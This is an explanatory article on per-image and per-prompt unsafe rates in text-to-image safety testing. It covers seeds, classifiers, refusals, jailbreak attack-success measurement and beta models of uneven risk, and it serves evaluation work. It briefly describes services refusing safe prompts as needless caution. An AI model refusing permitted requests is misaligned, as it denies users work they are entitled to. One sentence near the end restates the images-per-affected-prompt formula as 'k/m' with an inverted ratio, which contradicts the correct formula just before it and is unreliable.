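# Per-prompt and per-image unsafe rates in text-to-image safety evaluation

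## What does each unsafe rate count?

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 or the image tool in ChatGPT, turns a written prompt into a picture. These models learn from large collections of captioned images, often gathered from the web with little filtering, and they can produce pornography, gore or hateful imagery, sometimes for prompts that do not ask for it. Researchers and companies measure how often this happens by running a list of prompts through the generator and having a classifier or a person mark the unsafe images. They publish the result as a percentage, under names such as unsafe rate, inappropriate probability or attack success rate.

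An unsafe rate may be a share of images or a share of prompts. These differ because a generator produces a different picture each time a user enters the same prompt. If a user enters a prompt ten times and two of the pictures are unsafe, 20% of the images for that prompt are unsafe, but the whole prompt counts as one that led to unsafe content. Over a long list of prompts, the two rates can differ widely, and published tests use both.

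### Prompts, seeds, images and flags

Stable Diffusion and many of its successors are diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt. A number called the seed determines the starting noise. With the same prompt, seed and settings, the generator makes the same image again, so a tester who wants ten different images for a prompt supplies ten different seeds. The settings stay fixed during the test and count as part of the generator, because changing the number of steps, or how strongly the prompt steers the image, can change how often unsafe images appear.

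A common source of prompts is Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a benchmark that Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They searched Lexica, an online collection of Stable Diffusion images and the prompts real users wrote for them, for 26 words and phrases such as "vandalism" and "bodily fluids". They collected the prompts of the top 250 images for each search and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Few of the prompts look alarming as text, and an automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of them as toxic.

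Generating ten images for each I2P prompt produces 47,030 images, so a classifier usually labels each one safe or unsafe. An unsafe label is called a flag. NudeNet, one of three classifiers common in this literature, detects nudity by finding exposed body parts. The tester decides which parts count, and Schramowski and colleagues counted only genitalia. Q16, another of the three, covers inappropriate content in general. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors in a common space. According to *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Q16 compares an image's vector with a small stored set and flags the image unless the closest match is the "safe" one. Because Q16's training images included little explicit nudity, both teams combine it with NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either classifier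 flags it.

The third, SD-Checker, is the filter that shipped with earlier Stable Diffusion releases. It measures how similar an image's CLIP vector is to a predefined list of unsafe concepts. *Safe Latent Diffusion* decided against using it for measurement because it raised many false alarms, whereas *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) adopted it after comparing several checkers on images that people had labelled. An unsafe rate counts what a classifier flags, including its mistakes, so it depends on which classifier is used. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), which examined 7.94 million training images, a classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 1.21% of them, SD-Checker 2.43% and LlamaGuard-3 12.76%.

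Testers use these rates to compare different generators, or to compare one generator before and after a defence is added. Some defences use concept erasure, which edits the generator so that it no longer draws a chosen kind of content, such as nudity. Others leave the generator unchanged, such as the method in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, which steers each image away from a written list of unsafe concepts during denoising.

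### The flag table

The outcome of a test fits into a table with one row per prompt and one column per seed. A cell holds 1 if the classifier flagged the image and 0 if it did not. Suppose a tester runs five prompts with four seeds each and gets these flags:

| Prompt | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Flagged | Fraction flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
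| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

(In practice a column need not hold the same seed all the way down. Xue and colleagues compute each seed as 42 plus the prompt's position in the list plus the image's position within the prompt, so neighbouring prompts use shifted sets of seeds. For the definitions below it is enough that the images in a row come from different seeds.)

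Write $b_{ij}$ for the flag of prompt $i$ and image $j$, $N$ for the number of prompts and $k$ for the number of images per prompt. The per-image rate is the number of flagged images divided by the number of all images:

$$R_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} b_{ij}$$

The per-image unsafe rate here is 6/20, or 30%. It would stay the same however the six 1s were distributed across the rows.

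The any-of-k rate is the share of prompts with at least one flagged image among k:

$$R_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k} b_{ij}$$

The maximum over a row of zeros and ones is 1 if the row contains at least one 1. This is true for prompts 1, 2 and 3, so the any-of-4 rate is 3/5, or 60%. A prompt with at least one flagged image is an affected prompt, and it adds the same amount to this rate whether the classifier flagged one of its images or all four. The rate's name should include k because each additional image gives a prompt another chance to become affected. Xue and colleagues give both formulas with k = 10, and call the first the "Line-level ASR" and the second the "Prompt-level ASR", where ASR stands for attack success rate.

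The threshold can also lie between one flagged image and all of them. In the example, only prompt 1 has at least half of its images flagged, so a threshold of one half gives a rate of 1/5 = 20%. The I2P datasheet lists, for every prompt, the percentage of ten Stable Diffusion images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged, and it labels a prompt "hard" if at least half of its images are inappropriate.

The percentages in that datasheet are row fractions, like those in the last column of the table:

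$$f_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} b_{ij}$$

*Image-Perfect Imperfections* calls the same quantity a prompt's unsafe score. Its data consist of 1,334 prompts with ten images each from three versions of Stable Diffusion, 40,020 images in all, and the score lets a reader follow a single prompt from one version to the next. Averaging the row fractions in the example gives (100 + 25 + 25 + 0 + 0)/5 = 30%, the per-image rate again. This has to be so when every prompt has k images, because dividing each row total by k and then the sum by N is the same as dividing the grand total by Nk:

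$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} b_{ij} = R_{\text{image}}$$

The per-image rate also describes prompts, because it is the fraction of a prompt's images that are flagged, averaged over all prompts.

Another summary uses the highest row fractions, and *Safe Latent Diffusion* calls it the expected maximum inappropriateness. The tester draws 25 prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and records the highest row fraction among them. The tester repeats this many times (10,000 for Xue and colleagues) and averages the results. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, the average was 96%, while the per-image rate was 39%. In the five-prompt example it is about 99.7%, since 25 draws from five prompts will almost always include prompt 1.

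| Summary of the flag table | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image rate | Flagged images among all images | 6/20 = 30% |
| Average of row fractions | Flagged fraction of the average prompt | 30% |
| Any-of-4 rate | Prompts with at least one flagged image among four | 3/5 = 60% |
| At-least-half rate | Prompts with half or more of their images flagged | 1/5 = 20% |
| Expected maximum over 25 prompts | Highest row fraction in a random draw | about 99.7% |

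The same 20 images have thus yielded unsafe rates from 20% to almost 100%, all calculated correctly. The two rates that papers report most often are the any-of-k rate and the per-image rate. Dividing the first by the second gives a multiplier, here 60/30 = 2. Each affected prompt adds one to the count of prompts and between 1 and k to the count of flagged images, so the multiplier lies between 1 and k. It is 1 when every affected prompt has all k images flagged, and k when every affected prompt has exactly one flagged. In the example, 6 of the 12 images from the three affected prompts are flagged, and the multiplier is the inverse of that fraction, one half.

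The per-image, any-of-k and at-least-half rates are equal when k = 1. Each row then has only one cell, so the average, the maximum and the at-least-half threshold all give that cell's value, 0 or 1. If the tester had used only seed 1, all three rates would have been 1/5 = 20%. With only seed 2, they would have been 2/5 = 40%. The maximum over 25 prompts is still a separate measure, because it is taken across rows.

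*InGuard* (2026), a recent test of this kind, fixes the seed at 42 for every image and reports a "Risk Hit Ratio", the proportion of generated images that an automatic annotator flagged. For its 2,104 prompts about gore, the ratio ranged from 71.72% to 90.97% across five generators. Because each generator made one image per prompt, these figures are shares of both images and prompts. But with only one seed, readers can't tell a prompt that never gives an unsafe image from one that happened not to give one at seed 42.

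### When prompts have different numbers of images

The per-image rate can differ from the average of the row fractions when the rows have different lengths. Suppose the tester makes 20 images for prompt 1 instead of four, and the classifier flags all 20. The other four prompts keep their four images each. The pooled rate, which divides all flagged images by all images, rises from 30% to 61%, because 22 of the 36 images are now flagged. The fraction for prompt 1 stays at 100%, so the average over prompts stays at 30%.

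With $s_i$ flagged images out of $k_i$ for prompt $i$, the two calculations are

$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i s_i}{\sum_i k_i}, \qquad R_{\text{averaged}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{s_i}{k_i}$$

Pooling weights each prompt by its number of images, so prompt 1's weight rises from 4/20 = 20% to 20/36 = 56% after the change. The generator is the same, but the tester has sampled its worst prompt more often. Unequal image counts also distort the any-of-k rate, because a prompt with 20 images has 20 chances to become affected while the others have four. In this example the rate stays at 60% because prompt 1 was already affected, but it might have risen to 80% if the extra images had gone to prompt 4. To keep a proper any-of-4 rate, the tester would have to use four images from every row.

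In practice, some tests produce more images for some prompts than for others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test with 3,112 prompts meant to provoke policy violations. In the standard mode, these gave 3,112 images, so it does not matter that the card calls the 3,085 safe outcomes images in one place and prompts in another. In the "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before it draws, the first run yielded very few violations. OpenAI therefore ran the same prompts additional times and collected 6,944 images, 464 of them violating, for a pooled rate of 6.7%. Since 6,944 is not a multiple of 3,112, the prompts cannot all have had the same number of images. The average over prompts may be higher or lower than 6.7%, depending on which prompts got the extra runs, and cannot be calculated from the totals alone.

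Xue and colleagues' evaluation of I2P stops unless there are exactly 4,703 prompts and exactly ten distinct images for each. Without this completeness check, an interrupted run could leave some prompts with fewer than ten images without anyone noticing.

### Observed fractions and underlying probabilities

A row fraction describes only the images the tester made, but it also serves as an estimate of the per-prompt unsafe probability p, the chance that the classifier flags a new image made for that prompt with a fresh random seed. No finite test can measure p directly, and four images give only a crude estimate. Prompt 2 had exactly one flag in four images, which happens 29% of the time when p = 10% and 25% of the time when p = 50%, so the result hardly distinguishes between the two. A row with no flags doesn't show that a prompt is harmless either, because a prompt with p = 10% gives no flags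 in four images about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

Statisticians call the underlying quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate its estimand. For the per-image rate in a table with equal rows, the estimand is the average of p over the prompts, the expected unsafe probability m:

$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

Individual row fractions may be far from their p, but their errors average zero for any number of images per prompt. More images make the estimate of m steadier without changing the quantity being estimated. The average of row fractions still estimates m when rows have different lengths, provided that the tester fixed those lengths beforehand. Pooling the images from such rows instead estimates an average of p weighted by the number of images per prompt. The any-of-k rate estimates a different quantity for each k.

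Both p and m depend on more than the generator. A stricter classifier flags more images as unsafe, which raises p for the prompts that produced them. The choice of prompts also affects m. The prompts in I2P come from searches for inappropriate subjects, and OpenAI warns that its own adversarial prompts do not reflect what ordinary users type. An m of 30% on such a list does not mean that 30% of a product's images will be unsafe.

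### Refused and blocked requests

So far every cell of the table has held a 0 or a 1, but a commercial service often returns no image, which leaves the cell empty. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes two kinds of refusal. In a system-level refusal, the service blocks the request and returns an error or nothing. In a model-level refusal, the model replies in text that it will not make the image. In both cases the tester has to decide how to treat the empty cell, and that decision can shift the rate as much as a real change in the generator would.

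Suppose the tester adds an output filter to the five-prompt example, and the filter blocks three of the four unsafe images for prompt 1. One unsafe image remains for each of prompts 1, 2 and 3. If the tester counts blocked images as safe, the per-image rate falls from 30% to 3/20, or 15%. If the tester drops blocked images from the table, the pooled rate is 3/17, or about 18%. But prompt 1 then has only one image, which is unsafe, so its fraction is still 100% and the average over prompts is still 30%, even though the filter removed half of all unsafe images. The any-of-4 rate stays at 60% if blocked images count as safe, because one unsafe image for prompt 1 still got through.

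Refusing a whole prompt has a different effect. If the service refuses prompt 4, which had no flagged images, and the tester drops it, the per-image rate rises from 30% to 6/16 = 37.5% and the any-of-4 rate rises from 60% to 3/4 = 75%. The service scores worse because it declined a request it would have handled safely. Needless caution may deserve a penalty, but it is odd to include that penalty in an unsafe rate.

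The choice of denominator can greatly change the unsafe rate reported for a real product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* sorts the outcomes for all test prompts into safe images, blocked requests and unsafe images that would have reached the user. For sexual prompts, the older Images 2.0 had 10.4% safe, 87.6% blocked and 2.07% unsafe. Excluding the blocked requests raises the unsafe share to 2.07/(10.4 + 2.07), or 16.6%. For prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, where the filters blocked only 9.8%, the same exclusion raises the unsafe share from 2.45% to 2.7%. The two categories therefore have similar unsafe rates across all prompts, but among images that would have reached the user, the rate for sexual prompts is about six times as high.

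Whether to count blocked requests as safe or drop them depends on the purpose. A parent who wants to know how often a child's request will end in an unsafe picture should count them as safe. Someone studying the generator behind the filter learns little from either rule, since dropping blocked requests leaves only the images the filter let through. *UniSAFE* reports two rates. Its "non-harmful rate" is the proportion of prompts that end in a refusal or in an output with the lowest risk rating, and the second rate covers safe outputs alone. GPT-5 had a higher non-harmful rate than Gemini 2.5 in every task, and most of GPT-5's non-harmful outcomes were refusals. The open-source models in the same benchmark refused nothing, so the choice of rule doesn't affect comparisons among them, but it matters when a commercial service is included.

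When refusals are rare, almost any rule for counting them will do, as long as it is stated. *AtelierEval* (2026), which measures how well people and language models write prompts and is not a safety test, excludes submissions without an image from all its aggregate scores. Only one generator, Flux-Pro, refused any prompts, and human experts judged all 5 refused prompts to be safe. Those 5 refusals out of 7,200 prompts (0.07%) are too few to noticeably change an average.

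The cleanest solution is to grade the images before applying the filter, as OpenAI did for Images 2.0. In the standard mode, the grader found 685 violating images among 3,112, a rate of 22.0% that describes the generator. The prompt and image filters together missed 27 of the 685, which is 3.9% of the violating images and 0.9% of all images. In the thinking mode, they missed 58 of 464, which is 12.5% of the violating images but 0.8% of all 6,944. The filters missed a larger share of the unsafe images in the thinking mode, but the unsafe images they missed were a slightly smaller share of all images because that mode produced a much smaller share of unsafe images.

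## Why does the share of prompts with an unsafe image grow with the number of seeds?

Each new seed gives a prompt another chance to yield an unsafe image, and a prompt that has yielded one still counts toward the any-of-k rate however many safe images follow. Adding seeds therefore never lowers that rate. The per-image rate can rise or fall, because every new image adds to its denominator whether or not the image is unsafe.

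How fast the any-of-k rate rises with k depends on how unevenly the risk is spread across prompts. If every prompt has a small chance of producing an unsafe image, the rate approaches 100% as k grows, but if a few prompts produce all the unsafe images, it barely rises because extra seeds only add unsafe images to those same prompts.

### The chance for a single prompt

Some innocuous prompts have a sizeable chance of producing an unsafe image. According to *Erasing with Precision* (2025), a paper on evaluating concept erasure, the prompt "model, an oil painting" produces a nude about 13% of the time. Suppose the classifier flags every nude and nothing else, so that p = 0.13 for this prompt.

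One image is then safe with probability 0.87. If the images are independent, two images are both safe with probability 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.757, and four are all safe with probability 0.87⁴ = 0.573. The only alternative to four safe images is at least one unsafe image, which must have probability 1 − 0.573 = 42.7%. In general,

$$P(\text{at least one flag in } k \text{ images}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For this prompt, the chance of at least one flagged image passes 50% at five images and reaches 75% at ten and 97% at 25. The calculation subtracts the chance of no flags from 100%, because "no flags" can happen in only one way, whereas "at least one flag" covers one flag, two flags and so on. Adding the chances for ten images would give 10 × 13% = 130%, because it counts a batch with three nudes three times.

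The formula assumes that, for a given prompt, the seeds are independent draws, so one safe image doesn't change the chance that the next is unsafe. Diffusion models fit this assumption well, because each seed gives fresh noise and the generator stores nothing from earlier images. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for language models and notes that the assumption excludes cases such as an attacker who adapts the prompt after each failure. By the same reasoning, it excludes a user who asks a chatbot to "try again" in the same conversation, if the model's input includes its earlier picture.

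Different prompts, however, may share seeds. In the test by Xue and colleagues, neighbouring prompts have nine of their ten seeds in common. If certain seeds are more likely to produce unsafe images, neighbouring prompts will tend to produce them together, and the measured rate will be noisier. Its expected value stays the same, because the expected value of an average does not depend on whether its terms are correlated.

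### From one prompt to the whole list

The expected any-of-k rate is the average of this chance over all N prompts:

$$A_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k$$

The last sum, divided by N, is the expected share of prompts that are still clean after k images. One more seed adds to the rate only through prompts that stayed clean for k images and then fail on the next:

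$$A_{k+1}-A_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)^k$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the curve cannot fall. Each term shrinks or stays at zero as k grows, so the curve flattens. Prompts with a high p produce an unsafe image early, and the prompts that still have none are less likely to produce one on the next seed.

Putting the mean m into the single-prompt formula, instead of averaging the formula's results across prompts, gives too high a number whenever prompts differ. Take a list of two prompts, the oil painting with p = 13% and another that never produces a nude. The oil painting has a 75% chance of producing at least one nude in 10 images, so the true any-of-10 rate for the list is half of that, about 38%. Putting the two prompts' mean of 6.5% into the formula gives 1 − 0.935¹⁰, or 49%.

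Prompts differ widely in how often they produce unsafe images. Schramowski and colleagues made 100 Stable Diffusion images for each of 50 prompts of the form "<country> body" and checked them with NudeNet. On average 35% of the images were nude, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. Chance can't explain this gap. If every prompt had a 35% probability of producing a nude image, the share of nudes among 100 images would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and Japan would be eight standard deviations above the mean. These prompts differ only in the country named, so the thousands of unrelated prompts in a benchmark such as I2P are unlikely to be more uniform.

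### Upper and lower bounds

Even without knowing the individual probabilities, m and k confine the any-of-k rate to a range:

$$m\;\le\;A_k\;\le\;1-(1-m)^k\;\le\;km$$

For the lower bound, 1 − p lies between 0 and 1, so multiplying it by itself cannot make it larger. Hence (1 − p)^k ≤ 1 − p, which rearranges to 1 − (1 − p)^k ≥ p. Averaging both sides over the prompts gives A_k ≥ m.

The middle step uses concavity. Write g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k for the chance that a prompt becomes affected. For k of 2 or more, its second derivative is

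$$g''(p)=-k(k-1)(1-p)^{k-2}\le 0$$

so the curve of g bends downwards: an increase in p matters a great deal for a prompt that is nearly safe and hardly at all for one that will almost certainly fail anyway. For any such curve, the average of the function is at most the function of the average, a result known as Jensen's inequality. The average of g(p) over the prompts is A_k, and g at the average is 1 − (1 − m)^k. The oil-painting example was a case of this, with 38% on one side and 49% on the other.

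The last bound also follows from the concavity of g. A concave curve lies on or below each of its tangents, and the tangent to g at p = 0 is the line kp. Counting images gives the same bound, because km is the expected number of unsafe images per prompt and each affected prompt has at least one unsafe image.

For k of at least 2, the any-of-k rate equals m only if every prompt is either always unsafe or never unsafe, and it equals 1 − (1 − m)^k only if all prompts have the same p. The bound km is a good approximation when unsafe images are very rare. For example, with m = 0.1% and k = 10, the bound is 1%, while the rate for prompts with the same p is 0.996%. The bound is useless once km exceeds 1, because no rate can exceed 100%.

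### Two generators with the same per-image rate

Two imaginary generators that each produce 10% unsafe images illustrate the distance between the bounds. In the concentrated generator, a tenth of the prompts always give an unsafe image and the rest never do. In the even generator, every prompt has a 10% chance of giving an unsafe image with each seed (p = 10%).

| Images per prompt (k) | Any-of-k rate, concentrated | Any-of-k rate, even |
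|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 34% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 25 | 10% | 93% |

The concentrated and even generators have the same per-image rate, so measuring it on more images won't distinguish them. Their any-of-k rates differ, but only for k above 1. Someone could find and block the few prompts that lead to the concentrated generator's unsafe images. Blocking prompts would do little for the even generator, because any prompt can produce an unsafe image.

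Most real generators should fall between these two cases. If a fifth of the prompts had p = 50% and the rest had p = 0, the per-image rate would again be 10%, but the any-of-k rate would rise to 19% at k = 4 and then level off near 20%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar pattern in language models, where the average risk stayed about the same while its spread changed. They gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling configurations and collected 49 answers per prompt for each configuration. One of the parameters in these configurations is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer among the 49 rose with temperature.

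The histograms of p show why. A higher temperature lowered p for many prompts, but it also moved more prompts from practically zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancelled in the average but not in the any-of-49 rate, because 49 tries turn even a small p into a large chance of at least one harmful answer. At p = 3%, that chance is already 78%. In effect, the higher temperature moved the models from the concentrated pattern towards the even one.

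### Where the rate ends up for very large k

If p is above zero, (1 − p)^k shrinks towards zero as k grows, however small p may be. If p is exactly zero, it stays at 1. So in the limit,

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}A_k=\text{the share of prompts with } p_i>0$$

This limit does not measure how often unsafe images appear. Suppose every prompt on a list has a 0.1% chance of producing an unsafe image with each seed (p = 0.1%). On average, only one image in a thousand would be unsafe, but about 63% of the prompts would produce at least one unsafe image in 1,000 seeds, and about 99% would in 5,000.

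Researchers have tested the largest values of k on language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak (a trick to get round the model's training). The number of requests with at least one harmful answer was 6 to 60 times as high as with one answer each. Some of that increase may come from switching to random sampling, because the single answers were "greedy", meaning the model always chose the most likely next word. But the switch cannot explain why the number kept growing steadily with more samples for all the models.

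The limit also depends on what the classifier flags, since p is the probability of a flag. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which a language model answered each of 50 requests 100 times. The share of requests with at least one answer judged a success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on which of three automatic judges was used. The judge that gave 100% looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts any answer without one as a success. Some of the answers it counted were incoherent text that contained words from the request. A judge that scores 100 answers per request has 100 chances to make such a mistake.

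As the same paper points out, an any-of-100 rate is not an estimate of the chance that a single answer is harmful. The bounds show how little it reveals about that chance. Turned around, they give

$$1-(1-A_k)^{1/k}\;\le\;m\;\le\;A_k$$

With an any-of-100 rate of 50%, the per-image unsafe rate m could be anywhere from 0.7% to 50%. With an any-of-4 rate of 50%, the range is 16% to 50%. A large k therefore helps show whether a prompt can produce an unsafe image at all, but it makes the any-of-k rate a poor measure of how often the generator produces one.

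### A simple model of uneven risk

Papers report the any-of-k rate at different values of k, so a reader who wants to compare an any-of-10 rate with an any-of-5 rate has to convert one of them. That takes an assumption about how p varies over the prompts. A common choice is the beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, a and b. The density at p is proportional to

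$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

and the mean is a/(a + b). When a is below 1, the density piles up near p = 0, and when b is below 1, it piles up near p = 1. With both below 1 the curve is U-shaped: many prompts are almost always safe, some are almost always unsafe, and fewer lie in between. The concentrated generator is the extreme case of this, with a and b close to zero. The even generator is the opposite extreme, where both are very large and all the prompts crowd around the mean.

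The beta distribution makes the any-of-k rate easy to calculate. A prompt picked at random gives a safe first image with probability b/(a + b). The prompts that pass are, on average, safer than the full list. Keeping only those that pass multiplies the density by (1 − p), which adds 1 to the exponent of (1 − p), so p again follows a beta distribution, with b + 1 in place of b. The second image is therefore safe with probability (b + 1)/(a + b + 1), the third with (b + 2)/(a + b + 2), and so on. Multiplying these gives the expected share of prompts still clean after k images:

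$$E[(1-p)^k]=\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j},\qquad A_k=1-\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{b+j}{a+b+j}$$

Researchers in fields close to image safety took the model from work on repeated attempts at hard problems. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used a beta distribution to describe how often language models fail at coding and mathematics tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) applied similar ideas to jailbreaks.

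One published pair of rates determines both parameters. In Xue and colleagues' I2P test, FLUX.1 Dev had a per-image rate of 24.74% and an any-of-10 rate of 53.97%. The per-image rate gives a/(a + b) = 0.2474, so only the sum a + b remains to be found. A sum of 1 gives an any-of-10 rate of 54.1%, which is slightly too high, and a sum of 0.99 gives 53.97%. The fitted values are a ≈ 0.245 and b ≈ 0.745.

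With these values, the any-of-k rate is 46% at k = 5 and 63% at k = 25. If all prompts had the same p of 24.74%, the rate at k = 10 would be 94%, far above the published 54%.

The fitted curve also shows how similar the images from one prompt are in safety. A random prompt's first image has a 25% chance of being unsafe. The chance for the second image is 63% if the first was unsafe and 12% if it was safe. After ten safe images, the chance for the next one is 2.2%. Since 46% of prompts still have no unsafe image at that point, an eleventh image would raise the any-of-k rate by only about one percentage point (2.2% of 46%).

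From there, the share of prompts with an unsafe image grows slowly. When the number of seeds k is large, the share of prompts with no unsafe image falls roughly in proportion to k^(−a). With a = 0.245, a tester needs about 17 times as many seeds to halve that share. If every prompt had the same risk per image, two or three extra images per prompt would halve it.

### How far the model can be trusted

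The beta distribution's good fit to FLUX.1 Dev is no evidence that it is the right distribution, because a model with two free parameters can match almost any pair of rates. Very different distributions of p give the same two rates. For example, 54% of the prompts could have p = 46% and the rest p = 0, or 21% could always produce an unsafe image and the rest have p = 5.3%.

| How risk varies over the prompts | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 100 |
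|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution, a = 0.245, b = 0.745 | 25% | 46% | 54% | 63% | 74% |
| 54% of prompts at p = 46%, others at zero | 25% | 52% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 21% of prompts always unsafe, others at p = 5.3% | 25% | 40% | 54% | 80% | >99% |
| All prompts at p = 24.74% (fits only k = 1) | 25% | 76% | 94% | >99% | >99% |

The two patterns below the beta distribution are the extreme cases. If the published rates are exact, any distribution of p that matches both must give an any-of-5 rate between 40% and 52% and an any-of-25 rate between 54% and 80%. Converting from ten images to five is fairly reliable, but converting to a larger number is less so. At k = 100, the possible range runs from 54% to nearly 100%, so the model's estimate of 74% is little more than a guess.

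The natural test would be a published any-of-k curve for an image generator, showing the rate at several values of k. Image safety papers usually give the rate for only one k, although anyone with the full flag table can calculate the curve up to that k without generating more images. The closest substitute is in an appendix to *No Safe Dose*, which tested 256 prompts with 16 seeds each. Of all images, 15.58% were unsafe. Of the prompts, 57% produced no unsafe images, 40% produced them for some seeds, and 2% produced them for every seed.

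The model has two parameters, so we can fit it to two of the three reported rates and test it on the third. The per-image rate and the any-of-16 rate of 43% give a ≈ 0.16 and b ≈ 0.89. The model then predicts that 1.5% of prompts will be unsafe for all 16 seeds, or about four of the 256 prompts. The reported rate is 2%, or about five prompts. The extreme patterns fit this third rate poorly. If 43% of the prompts shared one value of p and the rest were at zero, practically no prompt would be unsafe for all 16 seeds. If some prompts were always unsafe and the rest shared one value of p, 13% of prompts would be unsafe for all 16. Assuming equal risk for all prompts fits even worse, because it predicts an any-of-16 rate of 93%.

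The beta distribution did well on the one image generator where it can be checked, but that check used the share of prompts that always fail, which depends on how many prompts have p near 1. Extrapolating to large k depends on how many have p near 0. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for repeated attempts in general, the density of p near 0 determines whether the share of prompts with no unsafe image falls as a power of k, and with what exponent. A test with ten images per prompt reveals little about that region, because prompts with p = 0.1% and p = 0.01% will both almost always produce ten safe images.

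For most of the commercial and open language models they examined, the any-of-k rate followed the expected power law, approaching 100% slowly. It rose faster for Llama 3 8B because the attack eventually succeeded on every prompt, and there were no very resistant prompts to slow the rise.

Some evidence also supports extrapolating. Kazdan and colleagues fitted the beta model to small samples of language-model attempts, averaging between one and a hundred per problem, and compared its predictions with the results of 10,000 attempts per problem. Its predictions were closer than those of older methods, one of which draws a straight line through the observed rates on a logarithmic plot. That line reflects the trend at small k, which may differ from the trend at large k. However, their fit used the number of successes for each problem, which gives much more information than two summary rates.

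The beta model also assumes that no prompt has p exactly equal to 0, so its any-of-k rate always tends to 100% as k grows. If an erased image generator cannot draw nudity for half of the prompts, its true curve will level off at 50%, and the beta curve will eventually rise above it. A curve that stays flat over a long range of k would strongly suggest such a ceiling.

### Unsafe images per affected prompt

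A published pair of rates yields one more quantity without any model. If N prompts get k images each, there are N × k × R_image flagged images and N × R_any affected prompts. Dividing one by the other gives the average number of unsafe images per affected prompt:

$$\frac{N\,k\,R_{\text{image}}}{N\,R_{\text{any}}}=k\times\frac{R_{\text{image}}}{R_{\text{any}}}$$

FLUX.1 Dev produced an average of 10 × 24.74/53.97 = 4.6 unsafe images out of ten for each prompt that gave at least one. For the run in *No Safe Dose*, the average is 16 × 15.58/43 = 5.8 out of 16. At k = 10, the concentrated generator produces 10 unsafe images per affected prompt, while the even generator produces about 1.5.

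Among prompts with at least one unsafe image, the average number of unsafe images is k/m, where k is the number of seeds per prompt and m is the per-prompt unsafe rate divided by the per-image rate. This average lies between 1 and k. A value near 1 means that the failures are mostly isolated, and a user who gets an unsafe image can probably avoid another by trying a new seed. A value near k means that the failures come from the prompts themselves, which produce unsafe images with almost every seed.

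The number of unsafe images per affected prompt can vary widely around its average. Under the beta fit for FLUX.1 Dev, about a fifth of affected prompts have just one unsafe image in ten, and about one in eleven have all ten unsafe. Prompts near the average, with four or five unsafe images, are not especially common.

The fraction of an affected prompt's images that are unsafe also depends on k. In the same fit, it is 54% at k = 5, 46% at k = 10 and 39% at k = 25. The fraction falls even though the generator is no safer, because prompts that first fail on, say, the twentieth seed mostly have a low p and lower the average.

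## How far apart are the rates for the same generator?

Two studies from 2026 report both rates for generators without added defences. The any-of-k rate was 1.3 to 3.2 times the per-image rate over whole prompt sets, and about seven times the per-image rate in two categories of prompt.

### Four generators with ten images per prompt

Before testing their own defence, Xue and colleagues measured four openly available generators: FLUX.1 Dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, PixArt-XL-2-1024-MS (here PixArt) and Qwen-Image. They made ten images for every prompt and flagged an image if either Q16 or NudeNet classified it as unsafe. NudeNet gives each body part it detects a confidence score, and they ignored detections that scored below 0.6.

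They used three prompt sets: all 4,703 prompts from I2P; 1,680 prompts from *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built to test chatbots that can read images; and MMA, 1,000 prompts meant to make a generator produce sexual images. With ten images per prompt, this comes to about 74,000 images per generator.

| Generator | Prompt set | Any-of-10 rate | Per-image rate | Multiplier |
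|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | I2P | 53.97% | 24.74% | 2.18 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | MM-SafetyBench | 43.12% | 13.36% | 3.23 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | MMA | 46.34% | 15.49% | 2.99 |
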